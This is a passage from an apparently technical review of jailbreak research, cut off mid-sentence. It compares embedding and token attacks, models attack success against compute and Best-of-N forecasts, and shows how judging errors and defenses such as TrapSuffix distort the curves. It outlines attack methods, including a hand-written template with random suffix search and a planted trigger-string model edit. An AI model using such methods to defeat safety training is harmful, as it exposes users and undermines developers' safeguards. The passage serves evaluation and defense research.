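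Their experiments, on ten harmful requests and three models with up to about a billion parameters, give some evidence about near matches. For each steered request, they searched the whole vocabulary at each position for the token whose activations came closest to the steered ones. No token came near a match, even at the first position, and the closest tokens usually spelled out the original request. When the researchers submitted that text, the model behaved as it did without steering.

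That search covered only prompts of the same length as the request. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. The examples therefore produced a similar result to steering through a different internal process.

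So the conclusion can be true even when the second premise is false. Looking for text that imitates a successful embedding is only one way to search for a jailbreak, and other text may still work when that search fails.

### How much control the extra capacity gives

One explanation for the gap between the two spaces is that vectors hold far more information. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix carries

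$$20 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 300 \text{ bits}.$$

Each embedding in the 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, 20 vectors hold

$$20 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 \approx 1.3 \text{ million bits},$$

more than 4,000 times as much. An attacker with so many more inputs to choose from might well find a harmful one even if no text prompt worked.

But most of that capacity may give no control over the output. Fort's result allows a rough estimate. One vector of Llama 2's size holds about 65,500 bits, and 100 tokens from its vocabulary hold about 1,500. If one vector controls 100 tokens, the attacker uses about 44 bits of input for each bit of output. Fort also found that a bit of input controls about as much output through tokens as through activations. At that rate, 300 bits of text would control only about 7 bits of output, or half a token.

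Text can control much more output per bit of input than Fort's result suggests. In the random-token task used by Panfilov and colleagues, 15 input tokens can make a model output ten arbitrary tokens by asking it to repeat them. That is two-thirds of a bit of output per bit of input, about 30 times the rate estimated from Fort's result. A text attacker can use skills the model already has, such as copying. Fort's result is better read as a measurement of what certain attacks achieved than as a limit on text.

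A jailbreak also needs little control over the output, because any of a vast number of harmful replies would succeed. If a plain request gets a harmful reply with probability $p$, the attacker must supply about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. In the sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, most plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. That suggests a probability of roughly one in 10,000 or higher, so the attacker must supply at most about 13 bits for those requests, far fewer than 300.

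There are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes, enough that some could work even if $p$ is one in $10^{60}$. If each suffix acted like an independent random draw from the model's possible replies, about $10^{30}$ of them would work. But suffixes are not independent draws, and a model that detects a harmful request whatever follows it could refuse after every one. The calculation therefore doesn't show that any working suffix exists.

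Embedding attacks don't seem to need their extra capacity. In the 2024 experiments, one appended vector worked about as well as several on most models. The attacks more likely succeed because small steps along the gradient reliably improve a vector, whereas a token attack has to make large jumps. If so, embedding attacks outperform token attacks mostly because embedding space is easier to search. The published comparisons can't confirm this, because moving from tokens to vectors changes both the capacity and the ease of search.

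### Models that turn images into tokens

Some newer systems fall between the two cases. They convert an uploaded image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the language model still receives discrete inputs. The conversion rounds to the nearest token, which blocks the gradient.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this with a "tokenizer shortcut", a continuous function that approximates the conversion. They used it to attack Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, and obtained harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. The images did better than text attacks with the same objective and needed a third of the compute, despite having 50 times as many input tokens.

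If these images still work after the real conversion rounds them, they show that a continuous search can find harmful discrete inputs. That would be much closer to the text case than an attack on Mini GPT-4. It would still not settle the text case, because an image with 50 times as many tokens has 50 times as many places to change, and ordinary text doesn't use image tokens.

An attacker's control over a model depends on which tokens the attacker can produce, so having more tokens to change doesn't guarantee it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) examined a system that converts each image into 128 tokens. Slight changes to the pixels replaced most of those tokens, even in attacks that failed to mislead the model processing them.

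Rando and colleagues also found that circuit breakers trained only on text attacks protected the models against their adversarial images. An attack that rewarded harmful replies might work better on images, as it did on text.

### Why rounding a vector to text fails

Replacing each vector with the nearest token, the obvious way to turn an embedding attack into text, fails. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied why. Their attack aimed to keep reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, thinking indefinitely, rather than to elicit harmful content. They optimized a single vector so that the model would tend to write "Wait" or "But" after each sentence. With the vector in front of its input, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 school math problems tested,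 compared with 2% of them without the vector.

After rounding, the attack was about as ineffective as before any optimization. Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies:

- They added random noise to the vector during the optimization, to find a vector that still worked after being moved.
- They rounded the vector to a token every 300 steps and then continued. The loss jumped after each rounding, and the jumps did not get smaller over time.
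- They measured distance in other ways and reduced the number of dimensions before rounding.

None of these worked. The optimization succeeded even with noise about ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's token embeddings, probably because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a total length of about $0.2 \times \sqrt{4{,}096} = 12.8$, but it typically moves the vector by only 0.2 along any one direction. If the attack depends on a few directions, random noise hardly affects them, but rounding can remove everything the optimizer added along them.

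Zhang and colleagues finally edited the model, replacing the embedding of a rare string of exclamation marks with the optimized vector. Including that string in a text prompt then made the attack work every time. This is a real danger for people who download models from strangers, but it isn't evidence about whether text prompts can break the original model.

If rounding the vectors to their nearest tokens fails, that rules out only one token sequence. For a single vector, testers could find out whether any token works by trying the whole vocabulary, which would take fewer evaluations than a standard GCG run. For 20 vectors, there are far too many sequences to try.

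Other methods have converted vectors to text more successfully. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty that pulls each vector toward the average token embedding, since most tokens lie near it. Once rounded to tokens, the suffixes succeeded for 38% of 200 requests on Llama 2, compared with 13.5% for GCG. With a stricter threshold for harm, the figures were 31.5% and 10%. ADC, a 2024 optimizer, also turns a continuous mixture into ordinary tokens.

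Keeping the vectors close to real tokens doesn't ensure that an attack will work as text. Li and colleagues kept theirs so close that rounding them to the nearest tokens always gave back the original request, word for word. The attack worked because of small differences that text can't express. Without them, the prompt is a plain request that the model usually refuses.

### A one-way implication

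The relation between the two spaces is easiest to see with sets. Let $T$ be the set of vector sequences that correspond to allowed text, $H$ the set of vector sequences that lead to harmful replies, and $R$ a region of embedding space that contains all of $T$. Then

$$R \cap H = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; T \cap H = \varnothing.$$

If nothing in the region causes harm, no text does. The reverse doesn't hold, because a harmful point in $R$ may lie outside $T$.

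A successful embedding attack doesn't prove that a harmful text prompt exists. As a contrived example, a program could refuse whenever every input vector exactly matches a token embedding and answer anything otherwise. No text prompt would break it, but almost every embedding attack would succeed. Real models have no such rule, but ordinary training only gives them token embeddings as input, so it does little to directly shape how they respond to other vectors.

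Mishra and colleagues report a possible example of real resistance in a version of Llama 3 trained to withstand attacks on its activations. Steering its activations still made it comply with 91% of 572 harmful requests. Forcing its reply to begin with "Here" worked for none of them, though this worked for 92.8% on the ordinary version. But forcing a single word is a very weak test, and a proper search may well find prompts that make the model comply.

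Suppose an embedding attack on a model succeeds with probability $a$ if harmful text prompts exist for that model and with probability $b$ if they don't. A success multiplies the odds that they exist by $a/b$. If embedding attacks break every model, whether or not it has harmful text prompts, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and a success doesn't change the odds.

The forward direction would be very useful to a defender, but it requires a region that contains every allowed token sequence. A small ball around the embeddings of one request contains only that request, so proving that the model is safe throughout the ball would not show that it is safe when a suffix is added. A region that includes every mixture of token embeddings at each position would cover all text of a given length. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem rules out using the whole space.

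The defender would also need to prove that no point in the region causes harm. A failed embedding attack doesn't prove this, as the first tests of circuit breakers showed. Training a model on embedding attacks may still make it harder to attack through text, but experiments would have to show whether it does, because the training guarantees protection against text attacks only if it removes every harmful point in the region.

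### Why unconstrained attacks can't rank models

An attack that succeeds on every request for every model gives all models the same score. The 2024 results came close, with 100% success in almost every setting, so we can't use them to judge whether Llama 2 resists adversarial text better than Mistral.

Even when an embedding attack's success rate is below 100%, it may rank models differently from a text attack. On AdvBench, Li and colleagues' embedding attack had its lowest success rate on Llama 2, where GCG had its highest. But the embedding attack's four scores were within 7 percentage points of each other, each with a margin of error of about 4 points, so its ranking is unreliable. GCG's scores ranged from 8.5% to 37.5%. On HarmBench, both attacks did worst on Qwen3.

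More limited embedding attacks may better predict how well text attacks work. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared 65 versions of Llama 3 trained to forget dangerous biology. Each embedding attack had to use the same vectors for every question, so the attacker could not use them to supply individual answers. When embedding attacks recovered more knowledge from a model, the best of five text attacks tended to recover more too. The correlation was strong, but almost all the models were successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so there were far fewer than 65 independent cases.

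The evidence is thinner for jailbreaks. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama 3, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks, which include embedding attacks, and the success of their five text attacks. Tampering attacks did correlate well with a commercial multi-turn attack. Nine models are too few to settle the question.

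Testers could also compare how much an attacker has to change the input before the attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues measured this for images and found that LLaVA needed about a third as much change as Mini GPT-4, although both had a 100% attack success rate. Schwinn and colleagues did not test whether such distances track robustness in language models. Even if they do, they might not predict robustness to text attacks, because a user can type any token, however far its embedding is from those in the original request.

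## What attack-compute curves can and cannot show

Testers can plot an attack's success rate against the compute it uses, instead of reporting a single rate. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, a longer run would probably have found more adversarial prompts. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the remaining requests may have no adversarial prompts, the prompts may be too rare to find within the budget, or the search may be stuck.

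### Success against models of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured such curves for two families of models. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion. Very small models can't hold a useful conversation, so most of the experiments used classifiers, for which a wrong label is an unambiguous success for the attacker. The classifiers had to do one of six tasks:

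- decide whether an email is spam (the Spam task)
- decide whether a film review is positive (IMDB)
- pick the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant
- pick the more harmless of two such conversations
- check whether two passwords match
- pick the longer of two words.

In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. The success rate covered only examples that a model had handled correctly before the attack.

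All three attacks appended tokens to the input. RandomToken tried fresh sets of 10 random tokens until the model made a mistake. GCG optimized 10 tokens, testing 128 candidates per step. BEAST built a 25-token suffix one token at a time and kept the seven most promising versions at each stage.

Howe and colleagues expressed the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the model. Pretraining a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about $1.8 \times 10^{12} N$ operations. The compute for a GCG step is also proportional to $N$, so a given number of steps uses about the same fraction of pretraining compute for every Pythia model.

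Success rose smoothly with compute for every attack and in both families. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute, the results roughly followed a straight line of the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b .$$

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds of success by $10^a$. With $a = 1$, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would reach about 9% with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. A line of this form always approaches 100%, so a good fit over the measured range is no evidence that the actual success rate would also approach 100% with more compute.

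Size alone did not reliably protect models. In the film-review task, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20%. In the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference in the word-length task. Larger models were consistently more robust in the refusal task, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those chat models had received.

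### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Before this training, a GCG attack on Spam that used $10^{-6}$ of pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used $10^{-5}$ of pretraining compute, only about ten times what the attacker uses on one email, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

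These attacks were also weak by the standards of jailbreak research. For the largest Pythia model, $10^{-6}$ of pretraining compute is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, less than a tenth of the budget that Ben-Tov and Sharif gave each optimizer. The curves for the adversarially trained models end at 128 GCG steps, or about 16,000 evaluations, while a standard GCG run uses 256,000.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. On such a plot, a line with slope $s$ means that

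$$\text{attack compute} \propto (\text{defense compute})^{s}.$$

With a slope of 1, doubling the defense compute doubles the compute an attack needs. With a slope of 0.5, the attack needs only about 1.4 times as much, so an attacker who also doubles their compute gains an advantage. On Spam, the slope was below 1 for every model size.

But the slope only compares how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow. Adversarial training is done once and protects a model against all attackers, while the plot counts the attacker's compute separately for each input. A defender could accept a slope of 0.5 if most attackers had to use the full amount of compute on every input. An attacker can also spread compute over many inputs by finding one suffix that works on all of them.

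The lines for larger models also lay further up and to the left, so attackers needed more compute for each unit of compute used on defense. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates a long way from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters. It would also require larger models to keep shifting the line, because at any fixed size the attacker gains when both sides double their compute.

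The results also depend on where the attacker puts the tokens. The adversarial training used suffixes. When the attacker inserted tokens 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came first, no model reliably stayed robust. Howe and colleagues ran this prefix test with only one random seed because it took a lot of compute, but the failure appeared across model sizes. An attacker can choose any position, so security depends on the highest success rate that any attack reaches with a given amount of compute, and the curve for a single attack gives only a lower bound on that rate.

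### From one request to a whole test set

The simplest curves to analyze come from attacks that make independent tries, such as Best-of-N, the random rewording attack by Hughes and colleagues. If each try at a request succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Requests differ in $p$, so the success rate on a test set is an average over them:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(n) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right].$$

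The average value of $p$ is not enough to predict how often attackers succeed with repeated tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* compares two defenses for Google's Gemma 2 9B. SAGE, which makes the model assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of individual tries. The other defense, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. Yet with 100 tries per request, attackers succeeded on 12 of 100 requests under SAGE and 10 under the classifier.

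If each try had the same 4.4% chance of beating the classifier on every request, which was the average, 100 tries would have broken 99% of requests. Only 10% broke, so the classifier's failures must have been concentrated in a few requests. For SAGE, the same calculation with its average of 0.2% gives 18% of requests broken, fairly close to the 12% observed. *Depth, Not Breadth* suggests that SAGE's failures are spread more evenly because its verdict is part of the model's randomly sampled reply, so every new try is another chance for a mistake.

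A spread of probabilities can also produce a power law, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The chance that any one request remains unbroken falls exponentially with $n$. Across a test set, the share of unbroken requests often falls much more slowly, because requests with tiny $p$ remain after the easy ones have broken.

Suppose the density of $p$ near zero is $C p^{b-1}$, for some positive constants $C$ and $b$. When $n$ is large, only small values of $p$ matter, and for those $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$. The unbroken share is then

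$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] \approx \int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-np}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b}.$$

The last step substitutes $u = np$, and $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many tries halves the share of unbroken requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the density of $p$ must have this form near zero if the curve follows a power law.

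The long-tail explanation fits an exception in the Best-of-N results, where success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Attackers succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the curve.

### A flat curve with no safe requests

The same formula can produce a long flat stretch if, for example, half the requests have $p = 10^{-3}$ and the other half have $p = 10^{-9}$.

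| Tries per request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.6% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% |
| 1 million | 50.05% |
| 100 million | 54.8% |
| 1 billion | 81.6% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% |

An attacker who keeps trying will break all of the requests, but the curve looks flat between 10,000 and a million tries, so a tester could easily conclude that half of them are safe.

If the harder half were safe, with $p = 0$, the rate after a million tries would be 50.00% instead of 50.05%. A test set of 200 requests would have 100 hard ones, and the chance that at least one of them breaks within a million tries is only about 10%, so the two cases would usually give identical results.

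A flat stretch of the curve still limits how large $p$, the chance that a single try succeeds, can be. If $n$ independent tries at a request all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$, because if $p$ were $3/n$, all $n$ tries would fail only about 5% of the time. After a million failures, that bound is about three in a million. This may be enough for a company that limits queries, but it doesn't rule out success for an attacker who runs a copy of the model and gets 1,000 replies a second, because that attacker could make a billion tries in under 12 days.

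The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. A request can have $p = 10^{-9}$ under random capitalization and a much higher $p$ when a person rewrites it.

### Forecasts from a small number of tries

When Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N in 2024, they tested it on the leading models of the time. With 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded 0.6% of the time. They fitted the curves with

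$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of tries. Near 100% success, the left side is approximately the share of unbroken requests, so this agrees with the power law above. Using only the first 1,000 text tries, they predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

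Later researchers improved the forecasts by estimating how $p$ varies between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 tries at each of 159 requests and fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a method that estimates $p$ separately for each request. That method assigns $p = 0$ to any request for which all 100 tries fail, and so predicts that further tries will never succeed.

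Feng and colleagues also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of tries, so testing with one try per request can miss the stronger attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random changes to letters when each attack had one try. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they succeeded for 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

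*Escaping Alignment* disputes that the exponent $b$ is fixed. In its experiments on a small Qwen model, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at hundreds of tries. The paper replaces the Beta distribution with a roughly log-normal one, which has fewer requests with extremely small $p$. With 10,000 tries on two Qwen models, its forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for forecasts using the Beta distribution.

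Researchers also disagree about what happens after an attacker adds an optimized suffix. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled many replies to each prompt and found that a GCG suffix could change a power law into a much faster, exponential rise. Their formula for the unbroken share after $k$ samples is proportional to

$$k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}.$$

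The exponential factor matters when $\mu > 0$, meaning that even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful reply. Under attack, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters clearly departed from a power law, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to one. The proposed explanation for the departure is that a strong suffix raises the minimum chance of a harmful reply.

According to *Escaping Alignment*, the exponential stretch could simply result from the limited number of test requests. Every finite test set has a hardest request, and once it is the only one likely to remain unbroken, the curve must become exponential. In the paper's data, smaller test sets reached this point sooner. This is a good reason not to treat an exponential stretch as proof that a suffix has changed the underlying law. But it doesn't rule out Halder and colleagues' explanation, because a suffix that makes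 the hardest requests easier would also make the exponential stretch start earlier.

### A ceiling can come from the fitted formula

All of these forecasts assume that every request will eventually break, which matters more for robustness than the dispute about exponents. The Beta and log-normal distributions give no weight to requests with $p$ exactly zero, and the power law approaches 100%, so the formulas lead to this conclusion whatever the data. Hughes and colleagues wrote that their trends suggest Best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request, but their formula would have implied that for almost any rising curve.

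Other formulas build in a plateau. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack by compute and fits their success with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. In the worked example above, the saturating exponential

$$0.5\left(1 - e^{-n/1000}\right)$$

fits the results almost perfectly up to a million tries. Someone who extrapolated from it would put the ceiling at 50%, although the true limit is 100%.

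An accurate forecast from 100 tries to 1,000 therefore doesn't show whether any requests are truly safe. With stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests in *Escaping Alignment* never broke. The paper's model treats their $p$ as too small to measure, which is reasonable for forecasting, but some of them could have $p = 0$ for that attack.

### How judging changes the shape of a curve

Some plateaus come from the way testers check replies. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at high numbers of tries. The program usually stopped trying a request once the AI judge had flagged a reply. If a person later decided that the reply was harmless, the request counted as a failure, even though the program had tries left. The researchers concluded that the plateau had wrongly suggested a limit on the attack.

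Judging errors can also make a curve rise even when the model is safe, because each extra try is another chance for a harmless response to be counted as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeatedly sending unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the test only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter AI judge and 42% in an informal manual check.

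Judge errors affect the forecasting results too. In *Escaping Alignment*, people read a sample of replies from a Qwen model and found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a second judge. Much of the curve based on the main judge therefore measures how often it flags harmless replies. The forecasts remained accurate with the second judge, which supports the method, but the number of tries needed to break the model depended heavily on the judge.

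### The same budget with a better kind of try

The probability $p$ depends on both the model and the attacker's method, so a better method can change the whole curve. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 tries per request to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random rewording alone. When they also put many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before each request, they needed 274 tries.

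*Depth, Not Breadth* reports a larger difference between attacks on Llama-3.1-8B defended with SAGE. Randomly changing letters, with 100 tries per request, succeeded for 3% of requests. Putting the request into a different format and sampling 100 replies succeeded for 67% of requests. For 24%, at least one reply contained details specific enough to be useful in practice. A tester who used only the random changes would have seen a curve close to zero and might have recommended the defense.

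The full gain required both the right prompt format and enough tries, because a single try with that format succeeded less than 5% of the time. Testers who vary only the compute or only the type of attack can miss such combinations.

When the attacker is an AI model, its capability also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs in which the attackers imitated human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A flat curve from an old attacker model may therefore show only that the attacker is less capable than the target. A newer attacker could succeed with the same number of tries, so a robustness result can go out of date even if the defended model doesn't change.

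### A defense designed to trap the search

The formula for independent tries doesn't apply to GCG, because each step starts from the suffix that the previous step chose. If a run gets stuck, its success curve goes flat regardless of how many adversarial prompts would work on the model.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, designed a defense to cause this. They fine-tune a small set of added weights so that certain "trap" tokens look promising to an optimizer but lead to harmless replies. The training needs no simulated attack:

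1. They append a random suffix $S$ to a harmful request, then make a second version, $S'$, by replacing some of its tokens with trap tokens.
2. They compute the token-forcing loss $\mathcal{L}$ for both versions, using a target reply that agrees to the request.
3. They train the model to reduce several quantities, including

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \mathcal{L}(S') - \mathcal{L}(S) + \gamma\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{safe}} - \mathcal{L}(S').$$

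Reducing the left-hand quantity makes the trap version's loss lower than the ordinary version's by at least a margin $\gamma$, so an optimizer will tend to swap in trap tokens. Reducing the right-hand quantity pushes the trap version's loss up from a preset level $\ell_{\text{safe}}$, so the model still doesn't comply. The optimizer should end up at a suffix that has a lower loss than its neighbors but doesn't make the model comply.

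Du and colleagues report an average success rate below 0.01% across a range of suffix attacks. Suppose a tester then ran GCG against the defended model for 4,000 steps, eight times the usual number, and never got a harmful reply. The model would look very robust on a plot of attack success against compute.

But running GCG for more steps can't separate the two explanations. It will fail at 4,000 steps if no suffix works, and also if many work but the search is stuck in the trap. The defense was designed to create such traps, so a stuck search is at least as plausible as the absence of a working suffix.

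Du and colleagues also don't assume that all working suffixes are gone. Another part of their training is meant to ensure that any suffix that succeeds contains recognizable trap tokens, so the defender can trace it. They report tracing 87.9% of attacks on average. That could help a company catch attackers, but it is different from having no adversarial prompts.

The training may also provide some real robustness. The model can reduce the left-hand quantity by raising the loss for the ordinary suffix $S$, which would make it less likely to comply after random text. However, random suffixes almost never work, so training on them may have little effect on the rare ones that do.

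Du and colleagues report that the defense also holds when the attacker knows the trap tokens. This is a more useful test than adding steps, because such an attacker can leave those tokens out of the search. An attacker could also avoid the distorted loss, for example by optimizing suffixes on the original model and trying them on the defended one, rewarding harmful replies directly as Geisler and colleagues did, or making independent random rewordings. If any of these worked where GCG had failed, a flat curve for GCG would reflect a failure of the search. The case for real robustness would be much stronger if all of them failed.

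Independent tries are useful here because they can't get stuck in a local optimum. They are inefficient, but a million failures still put an upper limit on $p$, the chance that a prompt of that kind succeeds. Four thousand failed GCG steps don't provide such a limit, because the search may have spent nearly all of them in one small region.

### When the model thinks for longer

Defenders can use compute during training and also while a model is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think longer before replying. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect. Longer reasoning made a variety of attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. There were important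 exceptions, including settings where more reasoning didn't help.

An attack's success rate may approach zero as the defender uses more compute, but it still depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose extra reasoning lowers $p$, the chance that a single try succeeds, from one in a thousand to one in a million. In a test with 1,000 tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 63% to 0.1%, which looks like an almost complete fix. With a million tries, that chance is 63% again. To measure the protection, testers would need to vary the number of tries and the amount of reasoning together.

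Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when made to reason longer. But this result assumes that attackers can't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

The formula for repeated tries suggests that a longer chain of reasoning gives an attacker more chances to get something harmful from a single prompt. If each of $m$ reasoning steps independently has a chance $q$ of containing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-q)^m$. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and Xiang point out that attackers may be able to extract it, and that a model that uses tools while it reasons can do damage before it gives a final answer.

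Extra reasoning may also help the least robust models least. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning improves robustness more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, which would favor models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training. Consistent with this, less robust models began to benefit from extra reasoning when the researchers limited how far an attack could change the input. If the hypothesis is right, a company can't rely on longer reasoning to make up for weak safety training. It would also have to pay for the extra reasoning on every query, including those from honest users, whereas it pays for adversarial training only once.

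## What the record of broken defenses supports

Researchers have published many defenses that stopped nearly every attack in their own tests, but other researchers then broke most of the ones they examined. They usually did so with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defense. Because most defenses that resisted generic attacks turned out to be breakable, a new defense that resists generic attacks is probably breakable too.

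Passing a generic test is stronger evidence of robustness when fewer weak defenses pass it. Suppose 10% of defenses are robust, and all of them pass, along with half of the weak ones. A pass then raises the probability that a defense is robust from 10% to 18%. If all the weak ones pass too, the probability stays at 10%. Published defenses are probably closer to the second case, since few researchers would publish a defense that fails against the standard attacks.

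### The precedent from image classifiers

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image defenses from a single conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they gave the attacker no useful gradient but did not eliminate the adversarial images. For example, some defenses cleaned up each image with a step that has no derivative. The researchers ran that step normally but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they computed the gradient. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, the resulting gradient was accurate enough to guide the attack. With this and similar techniques, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

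The other two defenses used adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, trains a classifier on images that a gradient attack has altered to do as much damage as possible within a fixed limit. Under attack, this classifier still labeled 47% of images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its designers' claims.

Later defenders tested their work with their own adaptive attacks, but these often missed weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) circumvented 13 defenses published at leading conferences, even though their designers had attempted such tests.

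*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), a broader survey from the same year, reports less bleak results. It tested more than 50 classifiers with a fixed set of four attacks that were not tuned to any defense. Of the 49 classifiers that involved no randomness, 36 had accuracy under attack within 10 percentage points of the published figure. The other 13 fell short by more than 10 points, eight of them by more than 30. Madry and colleagues' classifier scored 44.04%, only 3 points below its published 47.04%, and the most robust classifiers in the survey all used some form of adversarial training.

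The published measurements for these classifiers largely held up, but the classifiers were still far from secure, since labeling 44% of attacked images correctly means getting more than half wrong.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that gradients are a poor guide for an attack, one of which is that attacks that ignore gradients do better than attacks that use them. Undefended language models come close to showing this sign, since RAL, the search that replaces gradients with random numbers, did about as well as GCG. A failed gradient attack on a language model is therefore weak evidence of robustness, as it is for an image defense that obfuscates its gradients.

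### Llama-2-Chat and R2D2

In 2023 and early 2024, the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 were among the hardest open models to attack. GCG succeeded for 54% of requests on the 7-billion-parameter version in one test, and for 30% and 38% on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions in another. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, work they first released in 2024, reached 100% on all three. They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest possible score for harm. The attack had three parts:

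1. They wrote a template by hand that surrounds the request with rules about how the model must reply.
2. They appended 25 tokens and changed a few neighboring ones at random, keeping each change that made "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply.
3. For difficult requests, they started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the template alone never worked. Adding the random search raised the success rate to 50%, and adding the better starting point raised it to 100%. The search ran for at most 10,000 steps from each starting point and tested one candidate per step, fewer tests than a standard GCG run uses. The gain over GCG's 54% therefore came from the template and the starting point, not from more compute. The comparison with GCG is less direct for the two larger models, because their GCG scores come from different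 requests and a different judge.

R2D2 is a more direct test of the inductive argument, because its designers trained it to resist GCG. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the HarmBench requests, describes the method. The researchers kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and, at each training step, improved eight of them with five steps of GCG against the current model. If $x$ is an attack prompt, $t$ the compliant reply that GCG tries to force and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ a fixed refusal, the training lowers

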